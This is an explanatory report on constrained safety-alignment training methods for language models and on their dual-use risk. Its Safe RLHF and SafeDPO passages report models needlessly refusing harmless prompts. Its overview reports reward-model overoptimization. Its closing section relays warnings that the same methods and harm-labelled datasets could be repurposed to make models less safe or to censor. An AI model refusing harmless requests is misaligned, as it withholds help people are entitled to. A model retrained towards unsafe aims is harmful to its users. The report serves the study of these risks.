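# Dual-use concerns about safety alignment methods for language models

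## What are safety alignment and dual use?

Safety alignment is the training that developers use to make a language model avoid harmful answers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, take in text and produce more text. Some alignment methods make the model as helpful as possible under the constraint that a measure of safety stays above a chosen threshold. Researchers who developed such methods have warned that someone else could use the same idea to make a model less safe but still useful. A similar debate arose in chemistry after a team used its drug-discovery software to design toxic molecules. Both are cases of dual use, a term from the oversight of science for legitimate work that can also be used for harm.

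### From raw text to an assistant

Developers build a language model in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. Its task is mostly to predict what comes next. After each mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but nothing in pre-training favours a careful answer over a dangerous one.

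Post-training comes next and takes less computing power but much more human labour. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two steps. Developers first fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data, in this case good answers written by people. Then they train it on human preferences. The methods this report covers belong to this second step.

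Safety alignment relies on preference data. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes each item as a prompt, two model-generated responses, and a crowdworker's label for the more helpful or more harmless one. Comparisons are useful because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they cannot write down a rule for it.

To train on these choices, developers turn them into numbers. The usual assumption is that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward function, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

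$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to choose either one. If the first answer leads by two points, people should choose it about 88% of the time. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, so that its scores make the choices in the data as likely as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no human has looked at, so developers can train on far more answers than people could label.

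In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards answers that score well. Wachi and colleagues write the goal as

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \text{distance from the reference model}$$

The reference model is the model before this step. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new model's probabilities for each answer have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that distance is penalised. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), keeps the reference model but drops the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the labelled pairs.

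Staying close to the reference matters in practice because a reward model only approximates what people want, and training hard against it pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores too highly. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half, trained a language model against one of the two and checked its answers with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed fairly well for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training consistently gave higher scores than the other.

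Bai and colleagues also measured how preference training affects a model's abilities. Their smaller models got worse at standard language tests, while those with 13 and 52 billion weights did as well as before or better. So in a large enough model, this kind of training can change behavior with little loss of ability. This is good for safety, but it is also the reason to ask what the same training would do if used for some other aim, since the model would presumably keep its abilities then too.

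### Why helpfulness and harmlessness get separate scores

If someone asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth and the model refuses to help, its reply is safe but useless. When training uses a single score for answer quality, scoring this reply high produces a model that refuses everything, but scoring it low discourages the model from refusing even when it should.

Bai and colleagues measured this problem using two datasets. For one, crowdworkers asked the model for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful of two replies. For the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two. A scoring model trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance (50%) on the other, so a scorer for helpfulness systematically favoured the replies that people had marked as more harmful. Language models trained only for helpfulness were also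 much easier to talk into harmful behaviour.

The depth of the conflict is less clear. Scoring models trained on a mixture of both sets could handle both, and larger models did so better. Bai and colleagues attributed part of the conflict to their own data, which had many examples of avoiding a harmful request but few of responding to one well. They still expected some of the conflict to be real and to somewhat reduce a cautious model's performance.

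Later work separates the two qualities more clearly. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators ranked the same pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The refusal about the candle wax would rank below a proper answer for helpfulness and at least level with it for harmlessness. They also labeled each answer as harmful or harmless. A ranking can't provide this information, because the less harmful of two answers may still be harmful.

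Two sets of labels give two scores: the reward function $r$ for helpfulness and a safety function $g$, which is high when an answer is safe. (Some papers instead use a cost, which is high when an answer is harmful.) Wachi and colleagues allow the two datasets to contain different prompts. With two scores, a developer can choose how to trade helpfulness against safety and can require a minimum level of safety. Because safety has its own score, training can also raise or lower it more or less independently of helpfulness.

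### Who can retrain a model

Typing a request into a chatbot does not change its weights. To change them, a person needs either a copy of the weights or a company that will run the training on the person's behalf.

The developer has the weights and can train the model however it likes. Its customers may have more limited access through a fine-tuning service, where they send in data and get the use of an adapted model. Such services are ordinary commercial products. On 30 June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced one for two sizes of Gemma 4, an open model from Google DeepMind (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless model customization for Gemma 4 models*, 2026). Customers can choose supervised fine-tuning, DPO or a form of reinforcement learning, and the service also covers other model families, including Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek.

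On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was limiting self-serve fine-tuning, which no longer accepts training jobs from organisations that haven't used it before. Existing active customers can create training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a company email that a user posted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Customers can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base models.

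The widest group is everyone with a computer that can handle an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and train further. Bengio and colleagues say these models have real advantages, because people adapt them to languages that large companies neglect and can keep sensitive data on their own machines. They also find that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove, that nobody can monitor their use the way a company monitors its own service, and that a release can't be undone, because copies persist after the original page is gone. In February 2026 they put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights could use them just as freely, though no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

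Training a model through a provider's service differs from holding its weights mainly in who chooses the training method. A customer of the service can use only the methods the provider offers, on the provider's computers and under its rules. Someone who holds the weights can run any published algorithm with any data and for any goal.

### What "dual use" means

In export control, "dual use" refers to goods with both civilian and military uses. The life sciences use the term more broadly, and a definition from that field fits best here. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) applies "dual-use" to the "knowledge, information, methods, products or technologies" of peaceful and legitimate research that others may appropriate for harmful purposes. The framework remains WHO's guidance, and *Questions and answers on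 governing dual-use research* (2026), also from WHO, supplements it.

The definition covers methods as well as products, so a training algorithm can be dual-use even if every model its developers have made with it is harmless. The framework deals with biology, but WHO adds that the principles behind its definition of dual-use research apply to other sciences. Bengio and colleagues define "dual-use science" in much the same way for AI.

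American usage used to be similar. The University of California's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*, a guidance page for researchers, describes dual-use research as legitimate work whose results can be used for both benevolent and harmful purposes. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced the policy behind that page with one against "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The new policy's list of definitions does not include dual use.

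Taken literally, the broad definition covers most of computer science, so it gives no guidance on what to worry about. WHO therefore has a stricter category, dual-use research of concern, for work that someone could easily misapply "with no, or only minor, modification". WHO also distinguishes a hazard, which is anything with the potential to cause harm, from a risk, which takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. An alignment method could easily be a hazard but a very small risk, for instance if people who want an unsafe model already have simpler ways to get one.

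### Misuse, misalignment and repurposing

Discussions of AI risk often treat three different problems as one. Misuse is a person deliberately using a model to do harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing fake letters from a bank. The model may be working exactly as its developer built it to.

A model can also go wrong without anyone intending it, because of a fault in the model itself. It may invent a medical fact, or it may be misaligned, which Bengio and colleagues define as tending to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

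Repurposing means taking a training method that was published to make models safer and applying it to an aim opposed to that of its developers. Bai and colleagues saw this possibility early. They called AI technologies dual-use and thought it a legitimate concern that others might use preference training for censorship, fraud or misinformation. They also recalled an accident in which researchers training GPT-2, an early language model, on human preferences reversed a sign in their code and trained the model to write text with negative sentiment that still read as natural language. The accident wasn't repurposing, but it showed that the procedure works just as well for a goal that nobody would defend.

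Constrained methods are general in the same way. Wachi and colleagues suggest that the safety function could measure political bias, gender bias, or the variety of a model's answers instead of harm. These suggestions are benign, but whoever supplies the function chooses what it measures.

In practice, these categories overlap. A model that someone has retrained for a bad purpose does most of its damage when people misuse it. Whether it is also misaligned depends on whose intentions count, because it may do what the person who retrained it wants while serving everyone else badly. But the remedies differ. A provider can respond to misuse by blocking an account, and a developer can respond to misalignment with better training, but neither step stops someone who has a published algorithm and a downloaded model. Only repurposing is the subject here. The question about hazard is whether a method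 that trades helpfulness against safety can also be used to lower a model's safety while keeping its helpfulness. If it can, the question about risk is whether that matters in practice, given what people can already do to a model without the method.

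## How does training under a safety constraint work?

The published methods of constrained alignment differ a good deal in their machinery, but most of them start from the same optimisation problem. Wachi and colleagues state it in this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[g(x,y)] \ge b$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, treated as a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the training prompts and the model's answers to them. The part to the left of "subject to" is ordinary preference training, which maximizes the average reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The part to the right is the safety constraint, which requires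 the average safety score $g$ to be at least $b$, a threshold the developer chooses.

### How the multiplier makes one score out of two

Training algorithms are good at raising a single number and have no natural way to handle a side condition. The usual remedy is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which moves the condition into the quantity to maximise:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[g(x,y)] - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

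A model that falls short of the threshold now loses points, and one that exceeds it gains points. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the term $\lambda b$ is constant, so the problem reduces to ordinary preference training with the combined score $r + \lambda g$ in place of $r$.

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much safety counts relative to helpfulness. At $\lambda = 2$, one extra point of safety counts as much as two points of helpfulness, and at $\lambda = 0$ safety has no weight. If the best model for helpfulness already meets the safety threshold $b$, the right value is zero. Otherwise the right value, $\lambda^*$, is the one at which average safety equals $b$. A lower value would produce a model that misses the threshold, and a higher one would sacrifice helpfulness for safety that the developer didn't ask for. At $\lambda^*$ the combined problem has the same solution as the constrained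 one, provided that some possible model exceeds the threshold rather than just meeting it. Wachi and colleagues consider this condition easy to satisfy in practice, because a model that refuses anything doubtful would satisfy it.

For any given $\lambda$ there is an exact formula for the best model:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) + \lambda g(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

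The formula multiplies the reference model's probability of giving an answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the combined score. It then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ makes the factors more extreme. An answer that the reference model would never write keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

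The proof is short. For a single prompt and any model $\pi$, substituting the formula gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r + \lambda g] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A Kullback–Leibler distance is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the left side is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$.

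Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. Each method instead trains a network to approximate the formula.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest in a shed, and the model can give only three answers. It can recommend using a hardware-store spray at dusk, which is safe and helpful. It can suggest burning the nest out with petrol, which is unsafe but quick and cheap, so raters who look only at helpfulness like it best. Or it can refuse. In this example, $\beta = 1$.

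| Answer | Reference probability | Reward $r$ | Safety $g$ | Probability at $\lambda = 0$ | Probability at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 72% |
| Petrol | 0.50 | 1.5 | −2 | 69% | 10% |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 6% | 18% |
| *Average reward* | 1.05 | | | 1.28 | 0.87 |
| *Average safety* | −0.50 | | | −1.06 | 0.70 |

At $\lambda = 0$ the three products are $0.3 \times e^{1} = 0.82$, $0.5 \times e^{1.5} = 2.24$ and $0.2 \times e^{0} = 0.20$. They sum to 3.26, and dividing each by that sum gives the percentages. At $\lambda = 1$ the combined scores are 2, −0.5 and 1, so the products are 2.22, 0.30 and 0.54. The petrol answer drops from 69% to 10%.

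Training for helpfulness alone lowered this model's average safety from −0.50 to −1.06. The training did not aim for harm, but the most rewarded answer was the dangerous one. At $\lambda = 1$, refusals triple because a refusal scores as well on safety as the good answer does, and only the reward distinguishes them.

If the developer requires an average safety score of zero, the multiplier that achieves this is about 0.49, and the model still recommends petrol a third of the time. A constraint on the average allows this because two safe answers scored +1 offset one unsafe answer scored −2.

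Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the trade-off on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. They used a cost $c$ instead of a safety score, which made the combined score $r - \lambda c$. For each value of $\lambda$, they relabeled the preference pairs by this score and trained on them with DPO. Automatic scorers then graded five answers to each of 2,000 test prompts. A model with only supervised fine-tuning had an average reward of 1.78 and an average cost of 10.63. DPO for helpfulness alone gave a higher reward, 6.16, but also a higher cost, 12.45. With $\lambda = 1$, the reward was 2.90 and the cost was −9.47. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the reward was 4.26 and the cost was −0.58, just under the limit of zero.

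That last model is the best of the set as the problem defines it. But the costs of its individual answers varied by about 17 points around the average, so a great many must have been above zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their objective controls the average cost but does little to limit the spread.

### Safe RLHF: adjusting the multiplier during training

A team at Peking University introduced this framework for language models in 2023, and says it was the first to do so. *Safe RLHF* fits a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model to the harmlessness rankings. Crowdworkers also marked an answer as harmful if it posed a risk in any of 14 categories, and the fitting procedure penalises the cost model for scoring a harmful answer below zero or a harmless one above it. Zero therefore marks the border between harmless and harmful, so a developer knows where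 to put the threshold.

The team started with a stricter condition, that every answer to every prompt must have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning has trouble guaranteeing that, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable offset. Training then alternates between updating the model and updating $\lambda$. The model update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with the current combined score. $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once it is under.

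Training started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA with 7 billion weights, further trained on 52,000 examples of following instructions. It readily gives both harmless and harmful answers, which is useful in this experiment. The team ran three rounds, each with new answers, new labels and newly fitted reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model and added the successful prompts to the prompt set.

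Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters also preferred the final model by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which means it would win about 89% and 80% of comparisons under the standard Elo formula. Crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when asked about helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when asked for one overall preference (62%).

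The team also tested whether $\lambda$ has to change during training. They trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the changing multiplier. In theory, the right fixed $\lambda$ leads to the same solution. The results may differ from the theory because the seven values leave wide gaps and a real training run stops well before the theoretical optimum. The experiment therefore shows that guessing a weight is unreliable, but not that a fixed weight must fail, and later methods fix $\lambda$ with good results.

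Safe RLHF has practical drawbacks that those later methods are designed to remove. A developer has to fit two extra models and run a reinforcement learning algorithm that is often unstable, while also tuning $\lambda$. The Safe RLHF paper lists the cost as a limitation, along with the method's restriction to single-turn conversations.

### The data that later methods share

The Peking team published its data and code with a warning about misuse. Most later methods train on the same family of data, start from the same reproduction of Alpaca-7B, and grade their results with the team's scorers.

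*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes the full dataset, which has 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question–answer pairs, each with a safety label that covers 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. It also has 166,800 preference comparisons, some with separate choices for helpfulness and harmlessness and some with a single overall choice. More than 28 annotators worked on it alongside AI labelling. Language models wrote over three quarters of the prompts, and fine-tuned versions of Llama wrote the answers. The experiments with the methods below mostly use a smaller release of about 27,000 training and 3,000 test entries.

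A shared dataset makes results easier to compare. But a quirk in the data, such as an odd standard for what counts as helpful, affects every paper that uses it, so agreement between those papers is weaker evidence than it seems.

### SACPO: one aim after the other

Wachi and colleagues, at the Japanese company LY Corporation and two research institutions, noticed that the formula for the best model splits in two. Since $\exp(a+b) = \exp(a)\exp(b)$,

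$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \underbrace{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)}_{\text{model trained for helpfulness}} \times\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda^*}{\beta}\, g(x,y)\right)$$

The first factor is, up to a constant, the model that results from training for helpfulness alone. So a developer can train for helpfulness first and then for safety, using the helpfulness-trained model as the new reference and $\beta/\lambda$ as the new penalty. In the wasps' nest example, multiplying the helpfulness-trained model's probabilities of 25%, 69% and 6% by $e^{1}$, $e^{-2}$ and $e^{1}$ and rescaling gives 72%, 10% and 18%, the same as training for both aims at once with $\lambda = 1$.

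Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization (SACPO) uses this idea. Each step is an ordinary preference-training run, so the method needs no reinforcement learning and no separate reward or cost model. The two steps can use different data and different algorithms. For example, one can use DPO and the other KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which needs only single answers marked good or bad. A developer can also check the model between the steps. In theory, the order of the steps doesn't affect the result.

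Wachi and colleagues used Alpaca-7B again, and GPT-4 judged each model's answers against those of the original Alpaca-7B. *Safe RLHF* had measured helpfulness and harmlessness on the same provocative prompts, but Wachi and colleagues found that on such prompts a judge tends to rate a safe model's helpfulness higher than humans would. So they measured helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 provocative ones.

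Training with SACPO for helpfulness and then for safety, using DPO in the second step, made models much more harmless but slightly less helpful. These models beat those from Safe RLHF on both measures, even though two of the Safe RLHF models had been through more rounds of data collection. With 83 safety prompts, a single answer moves the score by more than a percentage point, so small differences between variants mean little.

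Some results didn't follow the theory. KTO worked well as the first step but poorly as the second, and reversing the order sometimes changed the outcome noticeably. Wachi and colleagues offer only guesses about why. The theorem describes models that fit the formula perfectly, which a 7-billion-weight network doesn't do after a finite training run. Wachi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one, but this limit grows exponentially with the errors in the reward, the safety function and $\lambda$, so it guarantees little if the safety labels are poor.

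SACPO does not specify how to find $\lambda$, and trying several values means training several models. A variant called P-SACPO avoids this by training one model for helpfulness alone, retraining a copy with a deliberately high $\lambda$, and averaging the two models' weights in different proportions. In the tests, this worked better than averaging a helpfulness-only model with a safety-only one, but it is still a rule of thumb.

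### The one-shot method: computing the multiplier first

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, found a way to work out $\lambda$ before any training starts. Their tool is the dual function $D(\lambda)$, the highest value that the objective with the multiplier in it can reach for a given $\lambda$. Thanks to the exact formula for the best model, it has an explicit form:

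$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) + \lambda\,(g(x,y) - b)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

For any model that satisfies the constraint, the $\lambda$ term is zero or positive, so $D(\lambda)$ is never below the best value possible under the constraint. $D$ comes closest to that value at its lowest point, $\lambda^*$, and equals it there under the same mild condition as before. For the wasps' nest with a threshold of zero, $D$ is 1.18 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.92 at $\lambda = 0.49$ and 1.12 at $\lambda = 1$. The lowest point is at $\lambda = 0.49$, the value that makes average safety zero.

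The inner average runs over answers from the reference model, which already exists. A developer can therefore collect a batch of its answers, score each one for helpfulness and safety, and find the bottom of a smooth bowl-shaped curve in one variable. After that, a single training run with the combined score is enough. The same batch serves for other thresholds too. (Huang and colleagues express the threshold as a margin by which the new model must beat the reference model, which comes to the same thing.)

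A test of this on Alpaca-7B used 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. For eight different margins, the gain in safety was predicted from the scores alone, then measured after training the models. The predictions matched the measured gains well. The number of answers per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. About 600 prompts gave a stable $\lambda$, but with fewer than about 100 answers to each, the estimate was too high, which makes the trained model more cautious than necessary.

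The method has two versions, MoCAN and PECAN. MoCAN uses separate reward and safety models. PECAN uses only preference data. It first trains one model for helpfulness and one for safety, then compares their probabilities with the reference model's. In evaluations by GPT-4, MoCAN was the safest of the methods compared at any given level of helpfulness, including Safe RLHF and plain DPO. PECAN did slightly worse, which Huang and colleagues attributed to imperfections in its two preliminary models.

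The close match between predicted and measured safety confirms that the arithmetic works on a real network, but not that people would find the models safer by the same amount, because the same safety model supplied the scores for the prediction, the training and the measurement. The only evidence about people's judgments is the comparison by GPT-4, which is indirect.

### SafeDPO: a hard limit

All three methods constrain an average, whereas *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the stricter condition that the Peking team had written down and then relaxed, which allows no harmful answers at all. It replaces the reward of every unsafe answer with minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the formula gives unsafe answers no probability and divides all the probability among the safe ones. The wasps' nest model would recommend the spray 80% of the time and refuse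 20%. This assumes that the reference model gives at least some safe answers to every prompt, since otherwise there would be no safe answers to receive the probability.

SafeDPO enforces a hard safety limit by changing the preference pairs, because a network cannot train on infinite penalties. Each pair records which answer is more helpful and whether each answer is safe. Under the hard limit, any safe answer beats any unsafe one. If the more helpful answer is safe, the pair stays as it is. If it is unsafe and the other is safe, the safe one becomes the winner. If both are unsafe, SafeDPO drops the pair. It then runs plain DPO on the corrected pairs, with an optional margin that widens the gap between safe and unsafe answers. SafeDPO needs no reward model, cost model or multiplier, and no new answers from the model during training.

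When LG AI Research deleted the pairs with an unsafe winner instead of correcting them, the resulting model was far less safe. Models apparently need to be trained on pairs in which the unsafe answer loses.

On the 3,000 test entries, an automatic scorer rated about 97% of SafeDPO's answers as harmless, and GPT-4 rated all of them as harmless. Across five models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, the harmless share ranged from 95.5% to 97.9%. The automatic scorer is the Peking team's combined cost model, which *Safe RLHF* reports agreed with human labels of harmful and harmless about 86% of the time. At that error rate, a difference of one or two percentage points between methods could easily be noise.

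Kim and colleagues also had five people rate answers to 100 of the test questions, which is rarer in this literature than automatic scoring. The annotators rated SafeDPO 0.943 for safety and Safe RLHF 0.932, compared with 0.43 for the model before safety training. But they rated SafeDPO only 0.499 for helpfulness and Safe RLHF 0.497, compared with 0.868 for the original model, a loss the automatic scorers had not found. Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different definitions of helpfulness. Many of the test questions are harmful, and someone who counts a full answer to a harmful question as helpful will mark down a model that declines. This explanation seems right, but it also means that when papers claim a model became safer without becoming less helpful, as many of these do in some form, the result depends heavily on which questions the tester asks and what the judge counts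 as help.

A second test looked at needless refusals. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about killing another player in a video game, and 200 prompts that really are unsafe. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the results were:

| Training method | Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly (of 250) | Unsafe prompts that got a harmful answer (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
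| DPO for helpfulness only | 0 | 171 |
| Safe RLHF | 8 | 31 |
| SACPO | 6 | 28 |
| P-SACPO | 3 | 31 |
| SafeDPO | 31 | 0 |

SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers but refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts, while SACPO refused 6. Kim and colleagues attribute this to SafeDPO's hard limit. In their view, a model trained never to give an unsafe answer tends to avoid anything that resembles one, while a limit on the average leaves room for some unsafe answers. The comparison is imperfect because they trained SafeDPO and Safe RLHF themselves but used the two SACPO models as published, though that difference alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 25 prompts.

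In SafeDPO's theory, the ideal solution gives unsafe answers zero probability, but the trained models still produced some. A network has to learn this limit from 27,000 labelled pairs and generalise to prompts unlike any of them.

### Later variants and BSO

Several newer methods change what the constraint covers or when it applies. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two more. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the condition on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, so that many good answers can't offset a few very bad ones. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights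 unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is writing its answer, so the protection exists only where the operator runs this extra step.

BSO, or Bregman Safety Optimization, came out in May 2026 and puts SafeDPO into a larger family. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, subtract a finite penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe answer instead of setting it to minus infinity. With $C = 5$ the wasps' nest model would still suggest petrol about 1.5% of the time; as $C$ grows, the share shrinks towards SafeDPO's zero. For any two answers to one prompt, the formula then fixes how many times likelier the first should be than the second, and the incalculable $Z(x)$ cancels out:

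$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times \left(\text{odds that people find } y_1 \text{ more helpful}\right)^{1/\beta} \times e^{-C(s_1 - s_2)/\beta}$$

Here $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. Training pushes the model's ratios towards these targets. Any Bregman divergence can measure how far a ratio is from its target, and all of them lead to the same ideal model. One of them reproduces SafeDPO's training rule exactly. Nguyen and colleagues prefer another, which gives more weight to pairs in which a safe answer should rank above an unsafe one.

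They tested BSO on two small models, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, again using the smaller PKU-SafeRLHF release and the Peking team's scorers. On both models, BSO did better than Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO in helpfulness and harmlessness together, and a second automated judge, DeepSeek-V4, gave the same result for the larger model. No people rated the answers. Both models are much smaller than Alpaca-7B, from 2023, and the gap between the methods was narrower on the larger one, so BSO's advantage may shrink further with size. None of the tests described here, of BSO or the four earlier methods, used a model with more than 13 billion weights.

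The paper's most useful experiment varies the penalty, $C$. On the model with half a billion weights, small values left the model helpful but hardly safer, and 30 gave the best balance. From 40 upwards, the model became less helpful and its share of harmless answers also fell. According to the formula, a larger penalty can only make unsafe answers rarer, but in actual training, too large a penalty overwhelms the other signals and makes the model both less helpful and less safe. Developers therefore still have to find the right penalty by trial for each model and dataset, even when the theory gives a formula for the ideal result.

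Experiments now take little time or hardware, at least at the scale Nguyen and colleagues tested. They report that a training run took about 20 minutes for the smaller model and 45 for the larger on a single H200 chip.

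## What misuse have the authors of alignment methods warned of?

Researchers who publish alignment methods usually discuss misuse in a sentence or two near the end of the paper, under a heading such as "Broader Impacts". These statements describe quite different harms. Some concern a model that becomes less safe, some a model that refuses to discuss harmless topics, and some a model that works very well for someone with bad aims.

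### Making a model less safe

Wachi and colleagues give the plainest warning. They expect SACPO, their method of training for helpfulness and then for safety, to make models more trustworthy. But they add that any finished language model is open to abuse, and that the method itself could be repurposed, because its core idea "can be used to make LLMs [large language models] more unsafe".

The SACPO paper doesn't explain further, but another passage helps. It lists as a practical advantage that people can take a good open model that someone else has already aligned and realign it with "our desired metric". The passage has safer models in mind, but the mathematical justification is the same whatever the metric measures.

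Other papers are vaguer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2025) presents a method for reducing harmful answers, and its ethics statement acknowledges that people could misuse better alignment techniques "to bypass safeguards". It proposes transparent reporting, careful release and prioritizing safety applications, but doesn't explain what careful release would involve. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) examines how DPO can behave erratically as its settings change, and warns that someone could use the findings to make training fail on purpose. It concludes that openness about such failures does more good than harm.

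The problem is more concrete with datasets, because a collection of labelled harmful answers contains the answers themselves. When the Peking University team released the data for Safe RLHF, it warned that a bad actor could use them to fine-tune a model towards the opposite aims, and it discouraged anyone from doing so. The team gave similar warnings when it released PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, an earlier set of question–answer pairs with safety labels. It said that data meant for training harmless assistants could in theory be used to train harmful ones.

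Unlike most of these statements, *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) includes a specific restriction. Its method uses a small set of unsafe add-on weights, which the release policy withholds to avoid making harmful abilities more accessible. The protection is probably modest, since the base models and datasets are public.

None of these warnings explicitly describes the distinctive risk of constrained methods, which is that they could produce a model that is less safe but just as useful. The Peking team's mention of reversed aims comes closest. None of the warnings makes the comparison with drug discovery either. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) cites the 2022 paper on toxic molecules, but it discusses a general trade-off between misalignment and misuse and does not introduce a constrained training method.

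Wachi and colleagues did not test their own warning; they trained models to be more helpful and more harmless. The nearest published measurements come from baselines, the simpler methods that researchers run for comparison. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on helpfulness labels alone, the share of its answers that their automatic scorer rated harmless fell from 45% to 38%. The training ignored safety but did not aim to reduce it, so the result is weak evidence about what a deliberate attempt would achieve.

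### Suppressing content that isn't dangerous

In the first version of the SafeDPO paper, from May 2025, Kim and colleagues warn that someone could configure their method "to suppress specific types of responses beyond genuinely unsafe content", which could introduce bias or censorship. They also mention that flawed safety data could let harmful answers through or give people a false sense of security, but that would be an accident rather than misuse.

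The same paragraph presents SafeDPO's simplicity as a public benefit, because more developers will train for safety if it takes little effort. In the final version of the paper, training took about 23 minutes, compared with nearly ten hours for Safe RLHF including its reward and cost models, and a censor would save as much time as any other developer.

That final version, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, omits the warning. Its ethics discussion covers only the consent and pay of the people who rated answers for the study, and the offensive text they might see. Kim and colleagues do not explain why they removed the warning, which applies just as much to the revised method.

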